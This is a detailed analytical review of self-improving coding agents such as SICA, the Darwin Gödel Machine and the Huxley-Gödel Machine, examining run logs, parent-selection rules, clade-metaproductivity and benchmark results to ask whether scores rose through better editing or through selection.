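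| Iteration | 0 | 4 | 8 | 9 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 17% | 38% | 27% | 47% | 44% | 27% | 53% | 51% |

The drop at iteration 13 shows how greedy search differs from always editing the latest agent. Agent 13 did worse than agent 12 on three of the four benchmarks, and was slower and more expensive. Under SICA's rule, it would not have become the parent of agent 14, whereas a run that always edits the latest agent would have had to build on it.

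SICA gained 36 points in 15 iterations, while the DGM gained 30 points in 80 iterations and cost about three times as much. This doesn't show that greedy search is better, because the two systems attempted different tasks. SICA's top score of 53% is also the highest of 16 scores, each from 50 tasks, so it probably includes some luck. The agents from iteration 9 onwards averaged about 45%. Robeyns and colleagues also note that the five-minute limit probably held down the first agent's score, and that much of the early gain came from editing files faster and more cheaply. The Huxley-Gödel Machine paper later compared both SICA and the DGM directly with its own system.

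SICA shows that greedy search can improve a coding agent a great deal, which makes it hard to defend Zhang and colleagues' suggestion that open-ended exploration is essential for progress. Their own greedy run is further evidence against it, since it nearly doubled the first agent's SWE-bench score.

Robeyns and colleagues also describe a problem that supports the case for more exploration. Later ideas tended to be variations on the early ones, so if the first ideas were poor, such as a fixation on caching open files, the later ones often were too. The researchers expect this to make results vary more from run to run.

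An archive of possible parents might not cure this, because SICA already keeps an archive. It stores every earlier agent and its results, and the agent doing the editing reads them. The failed attempts should serve as examples of what to avoid, but apparently they could also keep the model proposing similar ideas. The DGM gives o1 one parent's code and one failed task, not the history of the search. That may protect the DGM from fixations, but o1 may also sometimes propose changes that another branch has already tried.

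Zhang and colleagues say their greedy run replicates SICA's approach. It follows the same rule for choosing parents but uses only the benchmark score, whereas SICA also counts time and cost.

### Other tests of an archive

The experiments in *Hyperagents* were repeated more times than those on the DGM. Zhang and colleagues ran each version five times, for 100 iterations per run. Each run covered two kinds of task at once, predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper and writing reward functions, the scoring rules from which a simulated four-legged robot learns to move.

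The median test score on paper review was 0.710 with an archive and 0.0 without one, and on robot rewards it was 0.372 with an archive and 0.116 without. The team reports both differences as significant at the 5% level. With five pairs of runs, the test they used can reach that level only if it is one-sided and the runs with an archive scored higher in every pair, so the advantage looks real.

But the comparison has the same flaw as the DGM's "latest" run, because each new agent automatically becomes the next parent. The gap on paper review also exaggerates the difference in skill. The first agent scored 0.0 there because its answers were in the wrong format, and at least one run without an archive fixed the format and scored about 0.56.

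A further experiment in the same project comes closer to isolating the archive's effect. The team kept the archive but drew parents from it at random, ignoring their scores. The result, averaged over the two kinds of task, rose from 0.030 to 0.428. It reached 0.532 with the usual rule for choosing parents, but the difference between the two rules was not statistically significant. The two medians for the runs without an archive average only about 0.06. An archive therefore seems to help a lot even when parents are chosen at random.

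The shape of the tree may explain this result. If each parent is chosen at random from all earlier agents, the hundredth new agent is on average about five edits away from the first. If each agent builds on the latest one, the hundredth is a hundred edits away and has inherited every mistake that later edits didn't repair. An archive therefore limits the damage from any one bad edit. Greedy search also does this by going back to the best agent, so the result doesn't show that an archive would beat greedy search.

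These runs were matched by number of iterations, not by compute, and an agent can make more or fewer model calls within an iteration. The team describes comparing runs with equal compute as a natural next step.

Later systems have kept more than one branch without a formula like the DGM's. In *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (Zhou, 2026), a single model chooses which earlier scaffold to build on and writes down what it expects the change to achieve and what result would prove that expectation wrong. It then saves several different versions instead of only the best. In the text-based game Crafter, the evolved scaffold scored 33 points higher than the initial one. That comparison measures the whole method, so it doesn't show how much the extra branches contributed.

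Zhou also cites a 2026 evaluation in which evolving a scaffold sometimes did no better than simple test-time scaling, or using more computing on each task, such as by making several attempts. Neither the DGM nor its greedy version has been compared with test-time scaling using the same amount of computing. If the first agent could match them by making more attempts, the choice between an archive and greedy search would matter much less.

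## What do the run logs show about why scores rose?

At least three explanations fit the DGM's rise from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench. Agents may have become better at editing their own code as their scores rose, so that each generation made more useful changes than the last. The edits may have fixed the failures that o1 diagnosed. Or the edits may have been unreliable, and the search made progress by building on the ones that happened to help.

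More than one of these explanations can be true, but they imply different results. If agents become better editors, scores should keep rising in a longer run. If scores rise mainly through selection, a cheap editor that makes many attempts might do about as well, and it matters little which failure o1 reads. Zhang and colleagues argue that agents became better editors, and their main evidence is the fixed-editor run. They also published the models' full output logs, which let Rong He test all three explanations on six of their runs in October 2026.

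### The fixed-editor run

In this run, the first agent writes every patch, using its own whole-file editor. The rest of the loop stays the same. A child can inherit a better editor from its parent and use it on benchmark tasks, but no agent uses that editor to write the next patch.

The design copies ADAS, an earlier method by three members of the DGM team. In *Automated Design of Agentic Systems* (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), a "meta agent" writes new agents as short Python functions. It reads an archive of earlier agents and their scores, describes a new idea, writes the code and revises it twice to make sure it is novel. The program then tests the new agent and adds it to the archive. In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote the agents and the cheaper GPT-3.5 ran them on visual puzzles. The agents solve puzzles or maths problems and never write other agents, so the meta agent doesn't improve, except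 that it has more examples to read. Even so, its agents beat the best hand-designed ones by 13.6 points out of 100 on a reading test.

The DGM's best agent scored 50.0% on SWE-bench when agents edited themselves and 39.0% when a fixed editor made the changes. On the Polyglot search subset, the scores were 38.0% and 28.0%. Zhang and colleagues report that the fixed-editor run improved early but soon tapered off. They conclude that self-improvement compounds because better agents make better edits.

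Runs with the fixed editor still gained 19 of the 30 points on SWE-bench and 14 of the 24 on Polyglot, so most of the rise didn't require the editor to improve. The remaining gap is measured from only one fixed-editor run on each benchmark. That gap is fairly convincing on Polyglot, where the rough test that gave a p-value of 0.06 for greedy search gives about 0.04 for the fixed editor.

Self-editing probably helped, but a higher final score doesn't show that better agents made better edits. Self-editing might also have helped by producing more child agents that worked, which would give the search more agents to choose from.

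### Did the edits repair the failures behind them?

Suppose o1 reads a failed attempt at the Django username task, the parent edits its own code, and the child then solves that task. This could easily be a coincidence. The child may just have been luckier, or it may have a better file editor that helps with every task. Comparing the username task with the parent's other failures would help, unless someone picked it for diagnosis because it looked easy to fix.

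The DGM's script rules out that problem by drawing the target at random from the tasks the parent failed. If the choice of target has no influence on the edit, the child is as likely to solve the target as any of the parent's other failures. The comparison therefore needs no estimate of how hard each task is or how much scores vary. The idea comes from a 1943 experiment by Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück, which tested whether bacteria mutate in response to a virus or independently of it.

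For edit $m$, let $F_m$ be the parent's failures that the child also attempted, and let $Y_m(t)$ be 1 if the child solved task $t$ and 0 otherwise. The probability that chance alone would make the target one of the solved tasks is

$$q_m = \frac{1}{|F_m|}\sum_{t \in F_m} Y_m(t)$$

If a child attempts 40 of its parent's failures and solves 5, $q_m$ is 12.5%. The sum of $q_m$ over all edits is the number of repaired targets expected by chance.

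The six logs cover the DGM, the fixed-editor run and the run that always edits the latest agent, each on both benchmarks. An edit counts if a failed task prompted it, the child worked, and the child attempted that task. There were 145 such edits (expected numbers are rounded):

| Run | Edits | Targets repaired | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, DGM | 23 | 0 | 2.8 |
| SWE-bench, fixed editor | 15 | 2 | 1.4 |
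| SWE-bench, latest agent | 19 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Polyglot, DGM | 53 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Polyglot, fixed editor | 16 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Polyglot, latest agent | 19 | 2 | 2.5 |
| All six | 145 | 12 | 16.4 |

The children solved 8.3% of the targets and 11.6% of their parents' other failures. The 95% interval for the difference runs from −8.2 to +2.0 points and includes zero, so there is no sign that diagnosing a failure made a child more or less likely to fix it.

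Ordinary significance tests aren't strictly valid here, because the result of one edit affects which agents become parents later. Rong He therefore used a test that works like a series of fair bets. A gambler starts with one unit of money and bets before each edit that the child will repair its target. The final amount is

$$E = \frac{1}{20}\sum_{\lambda}\prod_m \big(1 + \lambda\,(y_m - q_m)\big)$$

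where $y_m$ is 1 if the child repaired the target and 0 if not, and the stake $\lambda$ takes 20 evenly spaced values up to 1. If only chance is at work, the amount has at most a 5% probability of ever reaching 20, however the run picked its parents. It ended at 0.15, so the gambler lost most of the money.

The data would probably have revealed a large effect. If diagnosis had raised a target's chance of repair by 10 points, nearly double the usual rate, a simpler version of the test would have detected it 96% of the time. It would have detected a 6-point effect 72% of the time, so a small effect could have gone unnoticed.

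He also checked whether edits helped with tasks similar to the target. On Polyglot, the children did no better than chance on other failures in the target's programming language, and on SWE-bench they did no better on failures in the same repository.

Part of the reason may be that Claude writes the patch from o1's proposal alone, and that proposal is deliberately general. In a text comparison of DGM proposals on SWE-bench, a proposal was closer to the issue behind it than to another of the parent's failures only 58% of the time, where chance would give 50%. One failed attempt at one task is also thin evidence, a problem that Liu and colleagues later tried to fix.

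A general edit can be useful without helping its target more than other tasks. A tool that replaces an exact string instead of a whole file helps with nearly every task, so a child with that tool should fix the target failure no more often than the parent's other failures. The test would count this edit as undirected even though o1 had found a real weakness. The result therefore suggests that a different failure would usually have led to an equally useful edit, but it doesn't show that o1's diagnoses were worthless.

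Two of the designers' preset goals, "solve empty patches" and "solve context length", had no statistically significant effect on the problems they named when all attempts are counted. All eight working children that had the goal "solve empty patches" and were tested on at least 50 tasks submitted fewer empty patches than their parents. Their rate fell by 10.3 points on average, compared with 1.7 points for children with other topics. But this comparison leaves out failed attempts. Only 18% of attempts with the goal "solve context length" produced a working child tested on that many tasks, compared with 40% for other topics. Across the three SWE-bench runs, edits with a preset goal raised scores about as much as edits based on a failed task (0.34 and 0.33 points on average).

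### How much did a typical edit help?

A typical edit in the DGM's SWE-bench run repaired about 7 of 58 tasks and broke about 6. The 39 working edits raised the score by 1.1 points on average, about one standard error above zero. In the fixed-editor run, 24 working edits lowered the score by 0.7 points on average. The 1.8-point difference between the two averages is also about one standard error. If self-editing agents made better edits than the first agent, the advantage was too small to detect with this much data.

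Better parents didn't make visibly better edits either. He measured each parent's quality on half of the tasks and the child's gain on the other half, because if he had used the same tasks for both, a parent with a lucky score would have seemed to have worse children. The gain was about 1.5 points smaller for every additional 10 points of parent quality, although the 95% interval just includes zero. The average gain also fell by 2.1 points per 10 generations as lineages grew longer.

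These results make it unlikely that self-improvement compounds and accelerates progress, at least over 80 iterations, but they don't rule out some improvement in editing skill. A better agent has fewer obvious faults left to fix, so gains would shrink if editing skill stayed the same. This effect could hide a modest increase in skill.

The run that always edits the latest agent gives another way to estimate the average edit's effect. This run doesn't select agents by score, so the agent's score at any point is the starting score plus the effects of all the edits so far, plus some noise. The score started at 20% and never rose above 23.3%. By He's calculation, this would be unlikely if the average working edit had added more than about half a percentage point.

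### Selection among edits that average zero

Edits with an average effect near zero can still differ a lot from one another. In the DGM run, the change from parent to child had a standard deviation of 7.2 points. Some of that is test noise. In the "latest" run, the standard deviation was 3.3 points, and He takes this as the amount of variation that would appear even if the edits did nothing. Removing it leaves

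$$\sqrt{7.2^2 - 3.3^2} \approx 6.4$$

points of real variation. If the effects follow a bell curve around zero, about one working edit in six makes the agent better by more than 6 points, and about as many make it worse by that much.

The gains from good edits also tend to pass to an agent's children. On average, a parent that scored 10 points above the others had children that scored 6.5 points above the others. A search that keeps choosing high scorers as parents can therefore accumulate good edits one at a time. Five edits worth 6 points each would take an agent from 20% to 50%, and the best SWE-bench agent is six patches away from the first one.

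To see how much scores could rise through random edits and selection, Rong He simulated each SWE-bench run 2,000 times. The simulated edits had random effects that averaged zero and varied as much as the real effects measured in that run. The simulation also used the run's measured rate of working children, added test noise, and followed the DGM's rules for sampling parents and filling the archive. Simulated agents never became better at editing, and their edits didn't respond to failures.

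| SWE-bench run | Median best score in simulation | Range of the middle 90% of simulations | Actual best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DGM | 51% | 37–65% | 50% |
| Fixed editor | 44% | 31–59% | 39% |
| Latest agent | 24% | 23–27% | 23% |

Selection among edits that don't help on average is therefore enough to produce a rise like the DGM's. The best simulated agents score higher mostly because of lucky edits, not lucky test results. They are much better than the first agent, just as the DGM's best agent improved on Polyglot exercises that were not used in its search.

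The simulation also weakens the case for compounding. The DGM's median is 7 points higher than the fixed editor's, although neither simulation includes any improvement in editing skill. The difference comes mainly from the larger share of working children. The ranges are also very wide. If real runs vary this much, two runs of the same system would finish 11 points or more apart over a third of the time, so the actual gap on SWE-bench could be chance. (The DGM's three Polyglot runs varied much less, so the simulation may exaggerate how much runs differ.)

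However, the simulation shows only that selection could have produced these scores, not that it did. Its inputs come from the same runs it reproduces, so a good match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. The noise estimate also comes from agents that scored around 20%. Agents that score 40% or 50% probably have more tasks that they solve on some attempts and fail on others, which would make their scores noisier. If so, the real variation between edits was smaller than 6.4 points, and selection would have raised scores by less.

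The simulation matches the "latest" run almost automatically, because it assumes that the edits in that run had no real effect, so the simulated score could hardly have risen. The same model wrote the patches in all three runs, and the simulation doesn't explain why its edits would do almost nothing in one run but move scores by 6 points in the other two. It takes that difference as given.

### What self-editing did change

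The clearest difference between self-editing and the fixed editor is in how often the edited agent still worked:

| Share of attempts that gave a viable agent | Agents edit themselves | First agent edits |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, first half of the run | 43% | 42% |
| SWE-bench, second half | 55% | 23% |
| SWE-bench, whole run | 49% | 33% |
| Polyglot, whole run | 75% | 23% |

Zhang and colleagues give nearly the same totals for SWE-bench. The two methods started level on SWE-bench and then diverged. Over 80 attempts, the whole-run rates amount to about 39 working agents versus 26 on SWE-bench, and 60 versus 18 on Polyglot.

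With the fixed editor, edits to better agents failed more often. By He's estimate from both benchmarks, the odds that an edit succeeds are about one-seventh as high for an agent that scores 40% as for one that scores 20%. When agents edit themselves, the odds do not decline and may even rise slightly.

A likely reason is the first agent's whole-file editor, which becomes riskier to use as agents gain features and their files get longer. Another possibility is that the later agents' code is harder to break, much as biological populations can evolve to tolerate mutations better. The viability rates alone can't distinguish between these two causes.

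Self-editing alone isn't enough to raise the share of viable children. Agents also edited themselves in SWE-bench's "latest" run, but they never got far beyond the first agent's abilities, and their share of viable children was as low as with the fixed editor. Together, these rates offer some support for the DGM's key assumption that better coders are better at modifying themselves. Better agents seem to edit more reliably, though their successful edits don't seem to bring larger gains.

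This advantage is limited, as He points out. The viability rate started at 43% and can't exceed 100%, so self-editing can multiply the number of working children per attempt by at most about 2.3. This limit wouldn't apply to the gains from an editor that chose better changes.

### Feedback in simpler systems

Researchers have found similar results for systems that revise only a prompt. In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet improve its own instructions after seeing its answers marked against an answer key, then repeated this with wrong answers in the key. On three sets of science, logic and arithmetic questions, the final instructions did not do significantly worse than those written with the correct key. They think this is most likely because the revisions mostly gave general advice that doesn't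 depend on any one question, such as to reason step by step or avoid answering "unknown".

Melcer and colleagues also found that, in one setting, testing one new prompt at a time and rejecting it if it was worse did not significantly improve on accepting every revision, whereas testing five and keeping the best did. The benefit came from having more variants to choose from rather than from rejecting worse ones, and a higher viability rate would help the DGM in the same way.

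Feedback can direct an edit if the editing model is shown the failure itself. In Rong He's own experiments, the small model Qwen3-4B revised its instructions after being shown a question it had failed and the correct answer. It then solved that question in 14 of 27 cases, against 7.6 expected by chance. But its score on all 180 questions fell by 19 points on average, often because it had rewritten the line that controlled the length and format of answers. When He planted wrong rules in the instructions, such as rounding every arithmetic result to the nearest ten, the revisions raised the score by 5.4 points. In a second study, He prevented the model from changing the answer format and scored the revisions on new questions. Qwen3-4B was 20 percentage points more likely to repair a failure when shown the failed question itself than when shown a similar failure. For another small model, Phi-4-mini,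 the difference was 7 points and not significant. Scores on new questions rose mainly where many failures shared a cause that the model could fix, such as the planted rounding rule or bugs in an agent's helper code.

These experiments differ from the DGM in almost every respect, including the models, the tasks and what the editor sees, but they show that the test can detect directed repair when it happens. They also suggest that fixing the diagnosed failure is a poor goal in itself, because an edit can fix that failure and still do more harm than good.

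### Would newer models make better edits?

The DGM logs cover edits made by o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New), both from 2024. A near-zero average gain from those edits is weak evidence of what current models can do.

In a newer experiment, Ren and colleagues started from the DGM's first scaffold with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which solved 60.0% of 60 tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. In one run, the model read the agent's code, proposed seven improvements, and applied each one separately to the same parent. Six of the children scored between 76.7% and 83.3%, and the other scored 3.3%. Including that one, the seven children averaged at least 6 points more than the parent. Selection can't explain this gain because no one had selected the edits by score, and diagnosis of failures can't explain it because the model hadn't seen any failed tasks.

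This is still an easy case, because the scaffold has obvious gaps and these were the first improvements to it. The first adopted update combined several of the seven ideas and reached 81.7%. Four more adopted updates added only 5 points in total, and two updates along the way lowered the score. Edits by newer models may therefore also average close to zero once the obvious repairs are done.

Some screening is still necessary. Ren and colleagues normally reject new agents that fail basic checks, such as whether the code compiles and the tools can be called. Without these checks, the final agents averaged 59.4%, slightly below the starting score. These checks take much less compute than benchmark tests, and in this setting they were enough to preserve most of the gain.

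Selecting by benchmark score may also favour changes that suit the benchmark. In the same study, the DGM gained 26.7 points on the 60 tasks that guided its search, but the resulting agents scored 0.7 points below the first agent on SWE-bench Verified and 1.3 points below it on Polyglot. Ren and colleagues also produced agents without benchmark tests, and these gained 9.3 points on SWE-bench Verified and 5.3 on Polyglot. These averages cover only three runs of each method, but one would expect this contrast if score-based selection keeps some edits that help only on the tasks it uses.

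## Which agent should be modified next?

The DGM mostly picks parents that score well themselves, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM) picks parents whose descendants have scored well. Wang and colleagues at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology, including Schmidhuber, named it after the biologist Julian Huxley, whose idea of a clade it uses. They started from the DGM's code and changed how the search allocates its budget.

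"Huxley-Gödel Machine" argues that favouring high-scoring agents is too greedy, because an agent with a modest score may have better descendants than a high scorer. It calls an agent's capacity to produce better agents its metaproductivity, and the gap between this capacity and the agent's own score the Metaproductivity-Performance Mismatch.

A mismatch can have several causes. The agent may have been lucky in its tests, which retesting would show. Its code may be hard to build on, for example because a patch that raised its score also made the code easy for later edits to break. Or the agent may be good at fixing bugs in Django but bad at improving a scaffold. Retesting the agent would not reveal either of the last two problems, but its descendants' scores might.

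### Clade-metaproductivity and its estimate

Wang and colleagues define the clade-metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent $a$ as

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T}, a) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B \sim p_\pi(\cdot \mid \mathcal{T}, a)}\left[U\left(\underset{a' \in C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)}{\arg\max}\ \mathrm{Score}_\pi(a')\right)\right]$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree of agents, $\pi$ is the search method, and $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the tree when the budget runs out. $C(\mathcal{T}_B, a)$ is $a$'s clade in that tree, meaning $a$ and all its descendants. $\mathrm{Score}_\pi$ is the method's rule for choosing a final agent, and $U$ is the share of tasks that an agent really solves on average. CMP is therefore the expected $U$ of the agent that would be selected from $a$'s clade at the end of the search if the search modified $a$ now.

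The best agent to modify next depends on how many modifications are left. With only one left, it is the agent whose next child is likely to be strongest. An agent whose next few descendants will be mediocre may still be worth modifying when fifty are left, because later descendants could be stronger.

Nobody knows the true CMP during a run, so HGM estimates it from the tests so far:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a) = \frac{n^C_{\text{pass}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{pass}}(a) + n^C_{\text{fail}}(a)}$$

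The two counts are the numbers of tests passed and failed by all agents in $a$'s clade. Whenever an agent takes a test, HGM updates the counts for that agent and each of its ancestors.

Suppose agents A and B have two children each, and all six agents have taken 60 tests:

| Agent | Own result | Children's results | Whole clade | CMP estimate | Weight in the DGM's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
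| A | 30 of 60 | 15 and 12 | 57 of 180 | 32% | 0.167 |
| B | 20 of 60 | 33 and 36 | 89 of 180 | 49% | 0.053 |

HGM favours B, whereas the DGM's formula, which uses only an agent's own score and number of children, gives A about three times as much weight as B.

The estimate is an average, whereas CMP depends on the one agent that the search would select. Suppose one agent in a clade solves 60% of its tasks and nine others solve 10%. If all ten took 60 tests, the estimate would be 15%, although the search could return the agent that solves 60%. HGM reduces this problem by giving more tests to agents that do well. If it stopped testing the nine weak agents after five tests each, and they passed 4 of those 45 tests, the estimate would rise to 40 of 105, or 38%, which is still far below the best agent's 60%.

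### Drawing the parent by Thompson sampling

HGM could simply modify the agent with the highest estimate, but an estimate from 10 tests is much less certain than one from 200. It therefore uses Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 for choosing among options with unknown success rates. For each agent, HGM draws a random number from

$$\mathrm{Beta}\big(\tau(1 + n^C_{\text{pass}}),\ \tau(1 + n^C_{\text{fail}})\big)$$

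and modifies the agent with the highest draw. A Beta distribution covers the values from 0 to 1, and here it describes which success rates are plausible given the clade's results. The more tests a clade has taken, the narrower it is. The added 1s work like one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure, so an agent with no tests starts with an average of 50%.

The factor $\tau$ is the total budget divided by the remaining budget, so it rises from 1 at the start to 10 when a tenth of the budget is left. As it grows, it narrows all the distributions, so the search explores more at first and later mostly picks what looks best. Suppose one clade has passed 6 of 10 tests and another 100 of 200. At the start of a run, the first would get the higher draw about 72% of the time. With the same counts and a tenth of the budget left, it would do so about 96% of the time.

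In the example with A and B, the four children are also possible parents. They have no children, so their CMP estimates are their own scores. If these six were the only agents, HGM would choose one of B's children about 97% of the time at the start of a run, and the DGM would do so about 80% of the time. Both would seldom choose B itself. The main difference is that the DGM would modify A or one of its children about one time in six, and HGM almost never would. So both methods often rank the same parents highest, even when they rate A and B very differently.

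HGM has no good way to judge an untested agent. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (Darzi, Balija and He, 2026) points out that before an agent's first test, its draw is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, whatever its code looks like. In HGM's Polyglot run, the agents that the search started from and returned solved only 20% to 31% of the tasks. An untested agent's draw would beat that of a well-tested clade with a 30% success rate about 70% of the time. HGM may prevent this, because its pseudo-code refers to "expandable parents" without defining them, and new agents tend to be tested quickly. But the rule still ignores the parent's results, which would be a better first guess than 50%, since Rong He found in the DGM's logs that children inherit much of their parent's advantage.

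### Does an agent's own score predict its descendants?

To measure the mismatch, Wang and colleagues examined each search tree after the search had finished. For each agent, they took the highest share of tests that any of its descendants had passed, excluding the agent itself, and called this the empirical CMP. They then calculated how well it correlated with the number each method uses as a guide, which is the agent's own score for SICA and the DGM and the clade estimate for HGM.

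HGM's estimate needed an adjustment because it would otherwise include the result it was supposed to predict. The adjusted estimate excludes the agent's own tests and the whole branch that contains its best descendant. For example, if an agent has three children and the best descendant comes from the first, the adjusted estimate uses only the other two children and their descendants.

| Guide | SWE-bench, weighted | SWE-bench, unweighted | Polyglot, weighted | Polyglot, unweighted |
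|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICA: own score | 0.444 | 0.444 | 0.274 | 0.274 |
| DGM: own score | 0.285 | 0.406 | 0.383 | 0.357 |
| HGM: adjusted clade estimate | 0.778 | 0.512 | 0.626 | 0.873 |

A correlation of 1 means a perfect linear relationship, and 0 means none. The weighted figures give more influence to agents whose estimates are based on more tests.

An agent's own score only weakly predicts how well its best descendant will perform. HGM's estimate is a better predictor in every column, although its lead is small in the unweighted SWE-bench figures. The size of its advantage is hard to judge for several reasons.

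Some of these correlations rest on very few agents. SICA tests every agent on every task, and on SWE-bench it broke down after 360 tests. With 60 tasks, that is about six agents, and at most five of them can have had descendants, which is too few for the correlation of 0.444 to mean much.

The methods were also probably judged on different agents. Each correlation seems to come from that method's own tree, and the adjusted estimate exists only for agents with at least two children, since removing an only child's branch leaves no tests. The paper does not report how well agents' own scores predicted their descendants' performance within HGM's tree, which would have been the natural comparison.

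Noise alone could make an agent's own score look like a poor predictor of its best descendant's score. Suppose agents' true success rates have a standard deviation of 6 points, and a 60-task test adds about the same amount of noise. If the best descendant's score is equally noisy, even a perfect correlation between the true rates would be measured as only about 0.5. A clade estimate usually pools more tests, so it is less noisy. Some of HGM's advantage may therefore come from having more data, which the search could also get by testing the agent itself more often.

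The empirical CMP is also noisy, because it takes the highest score among agents that may have had few tests. Wang and colleagues noticed that many HGM agents did well on their first ten tasks and worse on later ones, because easy tasks tend to finish sooner when many run in parallel. A clade could therefore look productive because one barely tested agent had been scored mostly on easy tasks.

### What a perfect oracle would achieve

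Wang and colleagues also use CMP to connect their system to the Gödel machine. They prove that an oracle, meaning a source that always gives the true CMP, would be sufficient to implement a Gödel machine under four assumptions:

- Only the final agent's performance counts, and the search earns no reward along the way.
- Trials are repeatable, so an agent's chance of solving a task does not depend on when it tries or on what happened before.
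- Proofs use none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of the budget.

The appendix adds that the budget is finite and known, and that the Gödel machine's axioms include full knowledge of the utility function.

In this setting, the machine holds two agents at a time, a parent and its new child. It keeps one as the next parent, which then produces another child and uses one unit of budget. When the budget runs out, the machine returns one of the two agents it holds. It can't go back to an agent it dropped, so the final agent always belongs to the clade of the agent it just kept.

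The final agent's expected score is therefore the CMP of whichever agent the machine keeps, the parent or the child. A Gödel machine would have to prove which CMP is higher. With an oracle, it could compare the two numbers and keep the parent in a tie.

Wang and colleagues call the proof a simple observation, which seems right, because in any decision problem someone who knew the true value of every option could choose the best one. The theorem adds that CMP is that value when the machine can only keep a parent or its child.

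HGM, by contrast, keeps the whole tree and can return to any agent, so even the true CMP could be misleading. The first agent's clade is the entire tree, so it gets credit for the best agent found anywhere, even if modifying the first agent again would be a waste. The right quantity would be the expected score of the final agent chosen from the whole tree after a given agent is modified. Wang and colleagues define this too, as global metaproductivity, but consider it too broad and too hard to estimate.

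The theorem also gives no guarantee for an estimate that contains errors. HGM's estimate averages past test results and doesn't depend on how many modifications the search has left. ($\tau$ changes only how much randomness HGM adds.) The paper's title calls the method "an approximation of the optimal self-improving machine", which describes the origin of the idea better than it describes what the theorem proves about HGM.

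The result also requires the scoring to stay the same. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) uses CMP to choose parents in a system that can replace its graders during a run. It applies HGM's analysis only within periods when the graders are fixed. When a grader is replaced, the system deletes the test results that depended on it, since combining them with new results would mix different goals.

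### HGM against the DGM and SICA

Wang and colleagues gave all three methods the same first agent and a budget of 800 tests, each a single attempt by one agent at one task. On SWE-bench Verified, they used the 60 tasks from the first two stages of the DGM's testing, and GPT-5 wrote the modifications while the cheaper GPT-5 mini attempted the tasks. On Polyglot, Qwen3-Coder-480B wrote the modifications and Qwen3-Coder-30B attempted the tasks.

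| Method | SWE-bench Verified score | SWE-bench CPU-hours | Polyglot score | Polyglot CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First agent | 40.0% | | 20.3% | |
| SICA | 50.0% | did not finish | 25.4% | 572 |
| DGM | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| HGM | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

HGM narrowly came first on both benchmarks. On SWE-bench, its best agent solved 34 of the 60 tasks, the DGM's solved 32 and SICA's solved 30. The Polyglot percentages are consistent with a set of 59 exercises, of which HGM's agent solved 18, the DGM's 16 and SICA's 15.

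A score of about 55% on 60 tasks has a standard error of more than 6 points, so a difference of two tasks could easily be due to chance. The paper gives one result per method and benchmark, with no error bars or mention of repeated runs. The same tasks also guided the search, so all the scores are probably somewhat inflated. SICA's SWE-bench result is especially hard to compare, because its agents repeatedly exceeded the model's context limit and the run used only 45% of its budget.

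Even a large lead would not have shown that choosing parents by CMP caused it, because HGM also differs in how it chooses which agents to test, when to create new ones, and which to return at the end. To isolate the effect of CMP, the team could have kept those other differences and replaced the clade's counts with the agent's own counts when drawing parents.

The time savings are much larger. The DGM used 2.38 times as many CPU-hours as HGM on SWE-bench and nearly 7 times as many on Polyglot. All the methods had the same limit of 800 tests, so testing less can't explain the difference. Much of the savings probably comes from HGM's asynchronous design, in which a processor starts a new job as soon as it finishes one, instead of waiting for a whole batch to finish. Wang and colleagues argue that pooling results across a clade makes this design easier, because the search no longer has to test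 each new agent thoroughly before continuing. But the DGM might also have been much faster with an asynchronous design.

### HGM's agent against agents built by people

Wang and colleagues also ran a longer search, with 8,000 tests across all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. It started from an agent that had only a Bash tool and scored 53.2%, and it produced one that scored 61.4%. At the time, that agent beat every human-designed agent on the leaderboard that used GPT-5 mini. However, the search had chosen it using the same 500 tasks.

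The team therefore tested the agent on SWE-bench Lite as well. Of its 300 tasks, 93 are also in SWE-bench Verified, which leaves 207 that played no part in the search. They compared it with SWE-agent, the leading human-designed system among the officially checked entries in September 2025:

| Agent | Model | 207 unseen tasks | All 300 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| HGM's first agent | GPT-5 mini | 34.8% | 44.0% |
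| SWE-agent | GPT-5 mini | 39.6% | 47.6% |
| HGM's best agent | GPT-5 mini | 40.1% | 49.0% |
| SWE-agent | Claude 4 Sonnet | 48.3% | 56.7% |
| HGM's best agent | GPT-5 | 48.8% | 57.3% |

On the unseen tasks, HGM's agent solved 83 and SWE-agent solved 82 when both used GPT-5 mini. HGM's agent with GPT-5 solved 101 and SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet solved 100, but in that comparison the models differed as well as the scaffolds. One-task differences are effectively ties, and tying with the best checked human design is enough to justify the paper's phrase "human-level", at least for this benchmark at that time.

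The search produced an agent that solved 11 more of the unseen tasks than the first agent, a gain of 5.3 points. This is only slightly more than one standard error if we treat the two scores as independent, although the true uncertainty is smaller because both agents attempted the same tasks. Using GPT-5.1 Codex mini, the new agent also scored 27.0% on the Lite version of SWE-bench-Live, a benchmark of more recent issues. The previous best entry scored 24.7%, but the paper doesn't say which model that entry used.

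### Later runs with newer models

Other teams have since used HGM as a baseline for their own systems. Liu and colleagues ran it with the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and only 200 tests per benchmark. The score rose from 68.3% to 73.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8% to 77.9% on Polyglot.

These gains transferred unevenly. The scaffold from the SWE-bench run also helped two DeepSeek models on the same tasks, raising one from 50.0% to 60.0% and the other from 45.0% to 70.0%. The scaffold from the Polyglot run hardly helped on other benchmarks, where scores rose from 41.7% to 43.3% on a multilingual version of SWE-bench and fell from 16.7% to 13.3% on SWE-bench Pro. The large Polyglot gain may have come mostly from changes that suit short exercises. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they could afford few independent runs.

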